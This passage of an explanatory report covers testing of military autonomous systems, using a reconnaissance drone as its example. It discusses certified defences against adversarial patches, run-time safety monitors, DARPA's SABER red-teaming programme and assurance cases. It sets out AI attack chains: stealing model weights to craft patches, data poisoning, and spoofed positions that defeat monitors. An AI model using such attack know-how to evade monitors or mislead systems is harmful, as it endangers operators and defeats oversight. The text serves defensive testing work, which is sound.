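Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

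An adversarial patch can change the image by far more than the certified radius of 1.16. A patch one metre square, seen by our drone from 60 metres, fills 50 by 50 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch can change 7,500 values by up to 1 each. The size of the change can therefore reach √7,500, or about 86.6, which is nearly 75 times the radius. Even turning one pixel from black to white exceeds the radius, with a change of 1.73. Spread evenly over a 640 by 640 image, a change of 1.16 is about a quarter of one brightness level per value. The guarantee is therefore relevant to an attacker with access to the camera's data, but not to our opponent on the ground.

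The same paper proves that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, so a better calculation using only those values would not extend the guarantee to patches.

Testers also have to estimate p by sampling, and *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that a tight estimate takes many samples. If the model gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, a tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If it gives the same answer on all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91, and at 30 milliseconds per copy the test would take 50 minutes per image.

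The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so the drone would have to process many noisy copies of each image in flight to benefit from it. The noise makes the model's task harder, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

### Guarantees against patches

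Early defences against patches tried to clean up the image before the model processed it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke most of them with simple white-box attacks in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), and proposed what they describe as the first certified defence. Many later methods rely on the fact that a patch, whatever its pattern, can alter only one part of the image. Masking that part removes the patch's influence. Because the patch's location is unknown, these methods try masks in many positions.

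*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) tests a clean image under every possible pair of masks. If the classifier is right each time, no patch that fits under a single mask can change the method's final answer. For a square patch covering 2 percent of the image, placed anywhere, the method was right on 83.9 percent of clean ImageNet photographs and provably right on 62.1 percent even with the patch added.

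*CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes between certified recovery, which guarantees that the answer stays the same whatever the patch shows, and certified detection, which guarantees that any patch that changes the answer also sets off an alarm. *PatchCensor* (2021) points out that recovery may be impossible when the patch hides the part of the image that matters. Results for models that label every pixel suggest that detection, the weaker guarantee, is easier to achieve. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) certified 64 percent of pixels for detection with a patch covering 1 percent of the image, but 48 percent for recovery with a patch half that size. An alarm is less useful without an operator to look at the image, though the drone could try again from another angle.

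For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies that a patch can't hide an object completely. Detecting even a tiny part of the object counts as a success, and a patch may cover a small object entirely. A partial detection would be enough for our drone to register a truck, but a box around only half the truck's height would double the estimated distance.

Most certified scores come from clean test images, where the tester checks whether any patch could change the result. In service, the drone may receive an image that already contains a patch, and it has no clean original for comparison. *MRCert* (2026) therefore adds a separate score, the share of successfully attacked images for which a defence both restores the right answer and certifies it. A buyer should ask which score a supplier is quoting.

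A certified score complements an attack test. If a detector still finds 55 percent of trucks under the strongest patch tested, and a proof covers 35 percent, the true robust accuracy for that threat model lies between these figures. No adaptive attack can push it below 35 percent without going outside the threat model, for example by using a larger patch.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance uses a monitor to check whether the vehicle is about to break a safety limit and, if so, give control to a simple backup controller. This doesn't depend on a proof about the learned model. For example, if a drone must stay at least 20 metres above the ground and is about to drop below that height, the monitor switches to a backup controller that stops the descent and climbs.

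Many times a second, the monitor reads the drone's height and rate of descent. It then predicts how low the drone would go if the backup took over now. If the prediction leaves enough room, the learned policy's command passes unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over and keeps control until the drone has regained a safe margin. For this simple case, the switching height is

$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\min} + v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

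Here h_min is the lowest permitted height, v is the rate of descent, t_d is the delay before the backup takes effect, a is the deceleration it can achieve and m is a margin for errors. With v = 10 metres a second, t_d = 0.3 seconds, a = 5 metres per second squared and m = 5 metres, the backup takes over at 38 metres. If the drone descends twice as fast, the backup has to take over at 71 metres. A monitor with a fixed switching height would interfere too often at low speed or act too late at high speed.

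The policy can be as complicated as its developers like, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it. Testers have to check only the monitor, the backup and the sensor readings they use. But if false signals shift the drone's estimated position by 100 metres without failing the consistency check, a monitor that uses the same estimate will let the drone fly 100 metres past a boundary.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US F-16 fighters enforces a safety limit during flight. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and when it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force introduced the system in 2014, and by the early 2020s the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with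 saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are strong evidence that the approach works outside the laboratory, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the system should have acted and didn't.

### The X-62A flights

A sudden switch to a backup can ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary and colleagues developed a monitor that instead blends the two commands:

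$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β (beta) sets how early the backup intervenes. If β is 0.1 per metre, the backup has 5 percent of the control at a margin of 30 metres, 37 percent at 10 metres and all of it at zero. In most of the flight tests, the backup was a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

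In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested the monitor in five flights of the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous control. A human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and acceleration. The team reports success at all 14 test points, but in the acceleration test the measured value went beyond its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Their mathematical model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, predicts no overshoot. Because the theorem holds exactly only for the model, engineers should set the monitor's limit some distance inside the real one.

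The flights don't show how the monitor would perform with a learned policy, because a person was flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the monitor steered a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft. Results on small drones are closer to our example. In earlier outdoor flights, Singletary and colleagues' method stopped a quadcopter travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

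A well-behaved policy may never come near a limit, and then its flights won't test the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, therefore plans separate runs in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network. Testers can program this controller to head straight for the boundary. The plan also keeps a human safety pilot on board. A small drone can't carry one, so its first such runs should take place high above the ground with an artificial floor. Singletary and colleagues also used this approach, with a floor at 18,700 feet (5,700 metres).

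### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare a vehicle's height with a limit, but a camera image has no such limit. Some developers add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which estimates whether an image resembles the training data. The simplest version raises an alarm when the perception model's confidence is low. This often fails because networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike any in their training data.

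In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared such detectors on an ImageNet classifier and four collections of unfamiliar photographs. With each detector set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the confidence method wrongly accepted 67 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Their own method, which caps unusually large values inside the network, wrongly accepted 31 percent.

At that setting, our drone would get about 15 false alarms in the 300 images of a normal pass. To avoid turning back needlessly, it could react only when at least, say, 60 images are flagged. If the detector flagged 69 percent of the images over a new landscape, that would be about 207, well above the threshold. A single strange object is harder to catch, because a detector that misses it in one image will probably miss it in most others. An opponent with a copy of the detector can also design a patch that it won't flag. Testers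 therefore need to count alarms per pass and include the detector in their white-box attacks.

The perception model can be right even when an alarm goes off. It may correctly recognise a truck whose unfamiliar colour triggered the alarm, and turning back would then waste the mission.

### What a monitor can't check

A monitor can keep the drone above a minimum height because engineers can write that rule as a number and an altimeter can measure the height. The rule "photograph the right truck" is much harder to enforce. If a false position signal leads the drone to the western truck instead of the eastern one, the drone still flies at a safe height and inside its boundary, and the image looks familiar. A certified radius wouldn't help, because it guarantees only that small changes to the image won't change the answer "truck".

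To catch the mistake, developers would have to specify what makes a truck the right one and give the drone a way to sense it. If the order includes a registration number, the drone can try to read it. If the order gives only coordinates, the drone needs a second position source that the false signal doesn't affect, and a rule such as "take no photograph if the two sources differ by more than 30 metres". That rule would stop this error, but it wouldn't help if the intended truck had driven off and another had parked in its place, since both position sources would then be right.

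## Testing the whole vehicle in the field with a red team

A monitor can keep our drone above its minimum height, but it can't check whether the drone has photographed the right truck. To check that, testers have to send the complete vehicle on its mission while a red team tries to disrupt it. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, which comes later, users operate the vehicle in conditions as close as possible to real use.

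### A failure that no opponent caused

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that software failures had disabled more than a dozen drone boats during a US Navy test off California that May. The boats ran software from Anduril, an American defence company. Sailors warned afterwards of safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the incidents didn't point to fundamental flaws in its technology.

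The reply is partly fair, since tests exist to expose faults before anyone depends on the software. But unrelated faults would hardly ever disable a dozen boats in one test, so the boats probably failed for the same reason. In that case, sending more boats would not have made the mission much safer.

If a red team had been attacking that day, the testers might have credited it with stopping the boats. A field test therefore needs runs without an attack, in the same place and in similar weather, to measure how often the vehicle fails on its own.

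### The gap DARPA wants to close

The Pentagon has established procedures for testing its computer networks with red teams. When DARPA presented its SABER programme in March 2025, it said nothing comparable existed for AI on the battlefield. Military red teams lacked suitable tools, tested procedures and a place to practise, and no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying them.

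As a result, the security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown", according to *SABER*, DARPA's web page for the programme. The risks may be smaller than laboratory results suggest, because field conditions weaken many attacks, or larger, because laboratories usually try one attack at a time. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an opponent could combine attacks to cause real harm.

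Bastian also thinks earlier work has focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as other targets. He wants red teams to test ground vehicles thoroughly before the US Army puts the vehicles into formations with soldiers for tasks such as carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

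SABER is meant to test the hypothesis that a red team with the latest tools for attacking AI can assess these systems better than a team without them.

### Four ways to attack

DARPA groups the attacks into four types, abbreviated PACE. Physical attacks change the scene, for example by adding a printed patch. Adversarial AI attacks use an input calculated to make a model err. Cyber attacks break into the computers that store the data, train the model or run it. Electronic warfare uses directed energy, such as radio signals, to corrupt what the sensors record.

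A red team can combine these, for example by copying a model's weights from a computer, using them to compute a patch and placing the patch in the field. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". Stealing the weights can matter more than the quality of the pattern, since the strongest umbrella patterns lost most of their effect on unfamiliar models.

But the attack succeeds only if every step works. If attackers manage to steal the model 30 percent of the time, and an adversarial patch made using the stolen model works 50 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 15 percent of the time. Laboratory studies that start with a copy of the model report only the 50 percent.

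DARPA restricts the red team to attacks that affect the vehicle's AI.

| Attack | Allowed in SABER? |
|---|---|
| Stealing the model's weights to prepare another attack | Yes |
| Altering the weights or the sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
| Taking over the steering without touching the AI | No |
| Cyber attacks on command posts | No |

The restriction makes sense in a research programme, because without it the team might stop every vehicle by ordinary hacking and learn nothing about its AI. It also means a good result in SABER would not show that a vehicle is hard to stop, so a buyer would need a separate test for the attacks the programme leaves out.

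The programme covers "discriminative" AI, which interprets data. That excludes language models too, so the results won't apply to planners like the one Scout AI demonstrated.

### What the red team knows in advance

In the DARPA announcement, the red team starts without passwords, model weights or backdoors planted in the sensors. It has to obtain anything it needs during the exercise itself.

DARPA later qualified the rule in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), saying that the team will receive general information about each system. DARPA also plans to try white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Grey-box means partial knowledge of the model, and hidden-box presumably means that the attacker can't even observe its outputs.

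Testing against red teams with different levels of knowledge is better than following the original rule strictly, because the difference between the results shows how much a vehicle depends on secrecy. Suppose our drone completes 90 percent of its missions undisturbed, 80 percent against a team that knows almost nothing, and 40 percent against a team that has the model. The 80 percent figure describes the drone's first weeks in service, but 40 percent is the better estimate once an opponent has recovered the model from a crashed drone.

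The result of a test without advance access also depends heavily on how much time the red team has. Each SABER experiment lasts about a week, though the team can prepare between experiments. Even if the team fails to steal a model in that time, an intelligence service with two years and a larger budget might succeed.

The exercises include a working copy of the process for retraining models, so the red team can try to poison the data. DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will train on the poisoned images, which is realistic because a real attacker can't be sure of it either. But if the images never reach the model, the test provides some evidence about the developers' data checks but none about how the images would have affected the model.

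### A ground vehicle, then a drone

SABER consists of two nine-month exercises, each with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first month, the red team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline. In the later experiments, it adds whatever the programme has developed by then. A government team plans and carries out the attacks with tools from companies, while other research teams, the "blue" side, supply the vehicles. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces were Prussian and red ones the enemy.

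| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Autonomous ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal |
| The red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

One would-be bidder assumed the ground vehicle would come from DARPA's RACER programme. DARPA didn't confirm this in its answer, but said the team would have to consider several sensors at once.

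Average speed is an easy but incomplete measure of robustness. A vehicle that sensibly slows down when its sensors disagree scores lower, while one that fails to detect a ditch keeps its speed until it drives into it. Testers should therefore also count collisions, wrong turns and safety driver interventions.

The drone exercise is closer to our example. It uses a mission-level measure, and DARPA says the drones use AI to carry on when electronic warfare has cut off the operator. But one of its answers to bidders mentions decisions by "a human on-the-loop", meaning a person who supervises and can intervene. If that person corrects the drone during the exercise, the result will be better than the drone would achieve after losing its link.

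DARPA chose two very different vehicles so that attacks which work on both should also work on new systems. The ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the team can guess where to put a patch, while the drone may approach from any direction. The choice is sensible, but two vehicles are a small sample, and an attack that works on both might still fail on a third with a different combination of sensors.

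### Contracts and timetable

Three contracts are public. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's two-year contract, worth up to $4,699,075, began the same day, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which records 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026), which helps build the NRTK image tools, announced a two-year award of $4 million. It leads work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

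DARPA told bidders that making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme, so any repairs will need other funding. The red team will, however, share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. The publicity makes the work sound more protective than it is. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) has "defend" in its headline, and Kitware speaks of techniques to protect against attacks.

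If February 2026 was the programme's first month, its schedule puts the ground exercise between June 2026 and February 2027 and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. Two ground experiments would then have been due by the end of August 2026. The dates may have slipped, since DARPA originally expected to start in November 2025.

No results were public by early October 2026. They may never be, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish. So far, SABER is therefore useful as a test design but provides no evidence about how robust any vehicle is.

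### Scoring the red team

DARPA rates the red team with a single number:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If an attack cuts the average speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, P is 0.6. T is the time and C the cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ (theta) add up to 1 and express how much each quantity matters. A team scores well if it greatly reduces the vehicle's performance, quickly and at low cost.

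DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. The table uses invented figures, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Case | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.82 |
| More damage, same time and cost | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 |
| Same damage, less time and cost | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.22 |
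| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The more damaging attack raises R by 22 percent, enough to meet the third experiment's target. A team can raise R by the same amount by working faster and at lower cost, without making the vehicle perform any worse than before. That is a real advance for an attacker, but a reader who sees only R can't tell whether the attack did more damage or took less time and money.

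In the last row, a team that does nothing, at no cost and in no time, scores 10 percent more than the baseline attack. DARPA would be unlikely to accept this as progress, and a heavier weight on P removes the problem. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the baseline attack scores 1.72 and doing nothing scores 1.25. Still, the example shows why any report of R should also give P, T and C.

The scale can also change, because DARPA will set the limits for T and C from the baseline results of each exercise and may use different weights for the ground vehicle and the drone. The R scores of the two vehicles therefore can't be compared.

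DARPA's slides seem to contain a mistake about the drone exercise. They define P as N divided by B, where B is performance without an attack and N is performance under attack. For the drone, however, they give B as the mission success rate and N as the mission failure rate. Suppose the drone completes 90 percent of its missions without an attack. An attack that cuts this to 45 percent should give a P of 0.5, and a stronger one that cuts it to 9 percent should give 0.1. Using the failure rate as N gives 0.61 and 1.01 instead, so the stronger attack would be scored as the weaker one.

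The DARPA announcement of the same date supports the sensible reading. It defines P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, with a value between zero and one, and describes the red team as trying to reduce the drones' success rate. Its table of targets gives only the percentages by which R should rise, so the table alone doesn't resolve the conflict.

DARPA also calls 1/R a proxy for the security risk, but a low value indicates a high risk, because it means that the attack was damaging, fast or cheap.

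Above all, R reflects the red team's skill. Suppose one team lowers our drone's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, and a better team lowers it from 90 to 30. P is 0.89 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A buyer who hired only the weaker team would think the drone was robust. Testers can check a team by planting a few weaknesses in a vehicle and counting how many the team finds.

A rising score won't prove DARPA's hypothesis either. The team tests the same vehicle four times, so it may improve through familiarity as well as new tools. The vehicle's developers may also fix the flaws the team finds, which would lower R. A second team of similar skill, testing the vehicle in month nine with only the old tools, would help separate these effects.

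### What a few runs can show

Field runs are expensive, so there are never many of them. If a vehicle fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less likely than 5 percent. The highest rate they can't rule out is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

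For 20 runs this is about 14 percent, which is equivalent to the earlier result of 86 percent success. To claim a failure rate below 1 percent, testers need 299 failure-free runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the vehicle completes every run without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a failure to claim a rate below 1 percent. If they plan to allow one failure, they need 473.

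Three teams in DARPA's RACER programme completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to eleven miles each at a test in California in March 2023, according to HS Today's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test*. They had 12 vehicles and 16 days. At that pace, 299 runs would take about three months, and with daily retraining the version under test would be long out of date by the end.

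A seven-day experiment at the same pace would allow about 24 runs. If the red team tried four attacks, it would have six runs for each and none left for the baseline. Even if the vehicle withstood one of these attacks all six times, the attack might still succeed in up to 39 percent of cases.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Runs on the same day share the same light, dust and software. Suppose 24 runs are spread evenly over four days, and the correlation between results on the same day is 0.5. They are worth only about seven independent runs, and the limit rises from 12 to roughly 35 percent. The Navy's drone boats are an extreme case. If a dozen boats fail or succeed together because they run the same program, testing them all at once is closer to one trial than to twelve. Spreading the runs over more days and courses therefore helps more than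 repeating them on the same course in one day.

Small samples make SABER's score uncertain too. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions undisturbed and 12 of 20 under attack. P is 0.67, but the data are consistent with values from about 0.45 to 0.98. With the weights from the table and T and C at 0.5, R could be anywhere between 1.35 and 2.10. A rise of 10 or 20 percent between two experiments of this size could easily be due to chance. Each run of the ground exercise provides more information because it measures speed rather than just success or failure.

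### When the opponent picks a new attack

A failure rate from field runs is an average over the conditions the testers chose. If a share wᵢ of the runs uses attack i, and that attack succeeds with probability pᵢ, the runs measure

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

An opponent doesn't have to follow these shares and will use the attack with the highest pᵢ every time. Suppose the testers divide 300 runs evenly among ten attacks and see no failures. They can claim that the average failure rate is below 1 percent, but one of the attacks could still succeed 9 percent of the time, because it would raise the average by only 0.9 percentage points. An opponent who found that attack would stop the vehicle about one time in eleven.

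For an attack the testers never tried, w is zero, so the runs put no upper limit on p, however many more of the same kind they add. Our drone could survive 299 missions against patches, decoys and false position signals and still fail every time against a truck under the striped tarpaulin.

This is the reason to have people on the red team who invent attacks, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. DARPA eventually wants a software agent that recommends suitable attacks based on information about a vehicle. Such a tool would make it easier to repeat known attacks after each update. The programme's announcement contains no evidence on whether the tool would also find new ones.

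As with adaptive searches in simulation, when a red team adapts its attacks from run to run, the share of runs in which the vehicle fails is no longer a failure rate. A team that succeeds on its tenth attempt may have found an attack that works almost always, or it may have been lucky. To find out which, the team can stop searching and repeat the same attack in fresh runs. The runs from the search shouldn't count towards the result, because the team chose the attack for its success in them.

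The field report should then describe how well the best attack worked when the team repeated it, and how much effort and prior knowledge the team needed to find it. A reliable attack that five people can find in two days without access to the model is much worse news than one that takes forty people six months and a copy of the weights. SABER's T and C record part of this effort, which is a good reason to publish them separately.

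### One red team or two

Specialists disagree about whether cyber red teams or separate AI red teams should simulate attacks on AI. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue for merging the two, with AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, because an attacker looks for the weakest point in a system, whether it is in a model or in ordinary software.

They support this with counts from an earlier review of the literature. None of the review's 69 papers on cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported the scanning and break-in stages that are routine in cyber work, or the stage before an exercise when the parties agree on goals and rules. The counts show two separate research communities, but they are weaker evidence about practice, especially in the military, where red teams seldom publish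 what they do.

Cyber teams' experience is another argument for merging. These teams have established rules of engagement, ways of describing an opponent, shared tools and procedures for disclosing a weakness responsibly. They have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. Sinha and colleagues think it would be quicker and cheaper to extend these institutions to AI than to build new ones.

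Supporters of separate teams reply that AI differs in kind from other software. According to Sinha and colleagues, some want separate centres for reporting weaknesses in AI and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

A programmer can often fix a hole in ordinary software by changing a few lines, but Sinha and colleagues concede that researchers have made little progress against adversarial examples in more than a decade of study. They respond that conventional computer systems also have flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a weakness in modern processors, and that security teams manage these flaws by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder to carry out.

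DARPA has taken a middle course. Its red team combines all four kinds of attack, but its slides show the stages of AI testing and cyber testing separately, side by side. For a vehicle, the argument for a joint team seems stronger the more the attacks depend on one another. A group that can only compute patches will rarely obtain the model it needs to make them effective, while one that only breaks into computers may not know how to use the model's weights.

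But a merged team could neglect the AI. If it stops the vehicle on the first morning by getting into the control station through a weak password, it may see no reason to spend the rest of the week on adversarial patches. The owner would then change the password, but the perception model would remain untested. A simple safeguard is to reserve a fixed number of runs for attacks on the AI, whatever the team has achieved by other means.

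Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on models and should learn from cybersecurity, but they object to starting only when the product exists, an objection that applies to both kinds of team. They think a red team should question the plan from the beginning and continue through design, data, development and retirement, and should include people who know the task as well as people who know the technology. Most of their discussion concerns chatbots and similar systems, but the advice also suits vehicles, because a field test is an expensive way to discover a bad assumption. Before our drone's first flight, someone could have asked what it should do if its orders contain only coordinates and the truck has driven away.

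## From test results to permission to deploy

By the end of the field test, we have results from our drone's detector tests, simulated missions, backdoor scan, safety monitor trials and several dozen flights. Someone has to decide whether soldiers may use it. No formula converts these results into a yes or no, because they measure different things and some conflict. Engineers often combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 has long required a version of this, called a safety case, for military equipment.

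### An assurance case for the drone

The argument starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. For our drone, the claim might be that in daylight and clear air over open country, software version 12 brings back a usable photograph of the right truck on at least 70 percent of missions and stays inside its permitted area.

The team then lists the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true. The figures are invented, and most come from the earlier examples.

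| What has to hold | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds trucks in clear air | 92% found, pass mark 90% | No test images show snow | No flights over snow |
| It finds trucks in haze | 80% found in simulation, pass mark 75% | The real rate could be as low as 67% | Clear air only, until flights in haze settle it |
| A patch doesn't hide the truck | 55% found with the strongest patch, pass mark 60% | A better patch may exist | "No truck found" doesn't mean the site is empty |
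| It photographs the right truck | It noticed sudden position jumps but missed a slow drift | It may photograph the neighbouring truck | Only with a link, unless the order gives a registration number |
| The model has no backdoor | Clean scan, signed file, supplier records | The scanner may miss unfamiliar triggers | Only the scanned version may fly |
| It stays in its area | The monitor stopped every scripted attempt to leave | The monitor relies on a position that an opponent can falsify | Not over towns |

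Failing the patch test doesn't have to rule out deploying the drone. Missing a hidden truck does limited harm if the people who read the drone's results know that it can miss one. Allowing for such misses doesn't restrict how the drone flies, but it does make the drone less useful for confirming that a site is empty.

The restriction "only with a link" limits the drone's usefulness far more, because the drone is meant to finish its mission after losing the link. Developers could lift the restriction by adding a position source that false satellite signals don't affect, then repeating the slow-drift test. Until they do, the case must also state what happens if the link fails during a mission. If the drone turns back whenever it loses contact, an opponent can send it home with a jammer. Turning back is safe, but the testers should still count it as a failed mission.

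Flight tests of the whole vehicle show whether the claimed 70 percent success rate is realistic. Suppose the drone succeeded on 18 of 20 undisturbed flights, 16 of 20 against a red team that knew almost nothing about it, and 8 of 20 against a red team that had its model. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate on undisturbed flights is above 71 percent. Against the first team, it could be as low as 60 percent, so the claim is unproven, and proving it would take roughly 65 flights with the same share of successes. Against the team that had the model, the rate is at most 61 percent, so the claim is false.

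It would be more honest for the team to lower its claim to about 20 percent, the most that 8 successes in 20 can support, than to add "against an opponent who doesn't have the model" to the conditions of use. No commander can check that condition, and it may stop being true once a drone crashes in enemy territory. After lowering the claim, the team should ask whether the drone is still worth sending, which it may well be if it is cheap and unarmed.

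Doubts also add up. If dᵢ is the probability that line i of the table is wrong, then

$$P(\text{all lines hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_i d_i$$

With six lines and a 5 percent doubt about each, we can guarantee only 70 percent confidence in the whole argument. Most of these doubts are estimated by judgement, because nobody can calculate, for example, the probability that a scanner has missed a new kind of trigger. But the person who signs off on deployment can use even rough numbers to see where another week of testing would help most.

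One weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. People could make the same assumption about a drone with a good combat record. One remedy is to give the red team the assurance case as well as the vehicle, and ask it to find the step in the argument most likely to be wrong.

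### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known national rule on autonomous weapons and binds the whole Department of Defense. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and tampering in the supply chain, so a failure caused by the enemy still counts as a failure. The directive calls for weapons that are "sufficiently robust" but sets no pass mark, leaving the number to the people running each programme.

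An autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that testing has covered possible enemy actions. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because a type of target doesn't count as a selected target under the directive. Under that definition, a munition that ranks vehicles and picks one by itself, as ALMA did in Sweden, would count as autonomous.

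Our reconnaissance drone falls outside the directive because it is unarmed. But someone might fire at the truck it photographs, and if false position signals led the drone to the wrong truck, the result could be the same as if the drone had carried the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to targeting software and to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that would include our drone and a great deal of other military software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update.

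The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons, so it applies to our drone. It implements a broader instruction issued on the same day, the department's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). The manual comes closest to requiring the tests in the assurance case. Survivability testing must include data poisoning, evasion (inputs designed to cause a model to make errors) and other attacks on AI. Testers must hold back a set of data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Programme managers must give testers the training data and technical specifications, and testers are to help write contracts so that they also get the trained model. Many testers rely on weak black-box attacks because they lack this access, and the manual's provisions would solve that problem.

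The manual has gaps, though. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. For our drone, it therefore covers the perception model but not a policy trained by trial and error, and it wouldn't cover a language-model planner like Scout AI's. Evidence of robustness is weakest for these excluded components. The manual also requires testing with "extraction" attacks but defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, whereas security researchers use the word for stealing a model or its training data. A tester who followed the definition literally could meet the requirement without trying to steal the model.

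| Document | Status | Applies to our drone? | Who can grant exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | Binding | No, because it is unarmed | Deputy Secretary of Defense, for the senior review |
| Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Binding | Yes, except for a policy trained by reinforcement learning | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for systems on the oversight list |
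| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Advice | Yes | No exception needed |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) | Advice | Yes | No exception needed |

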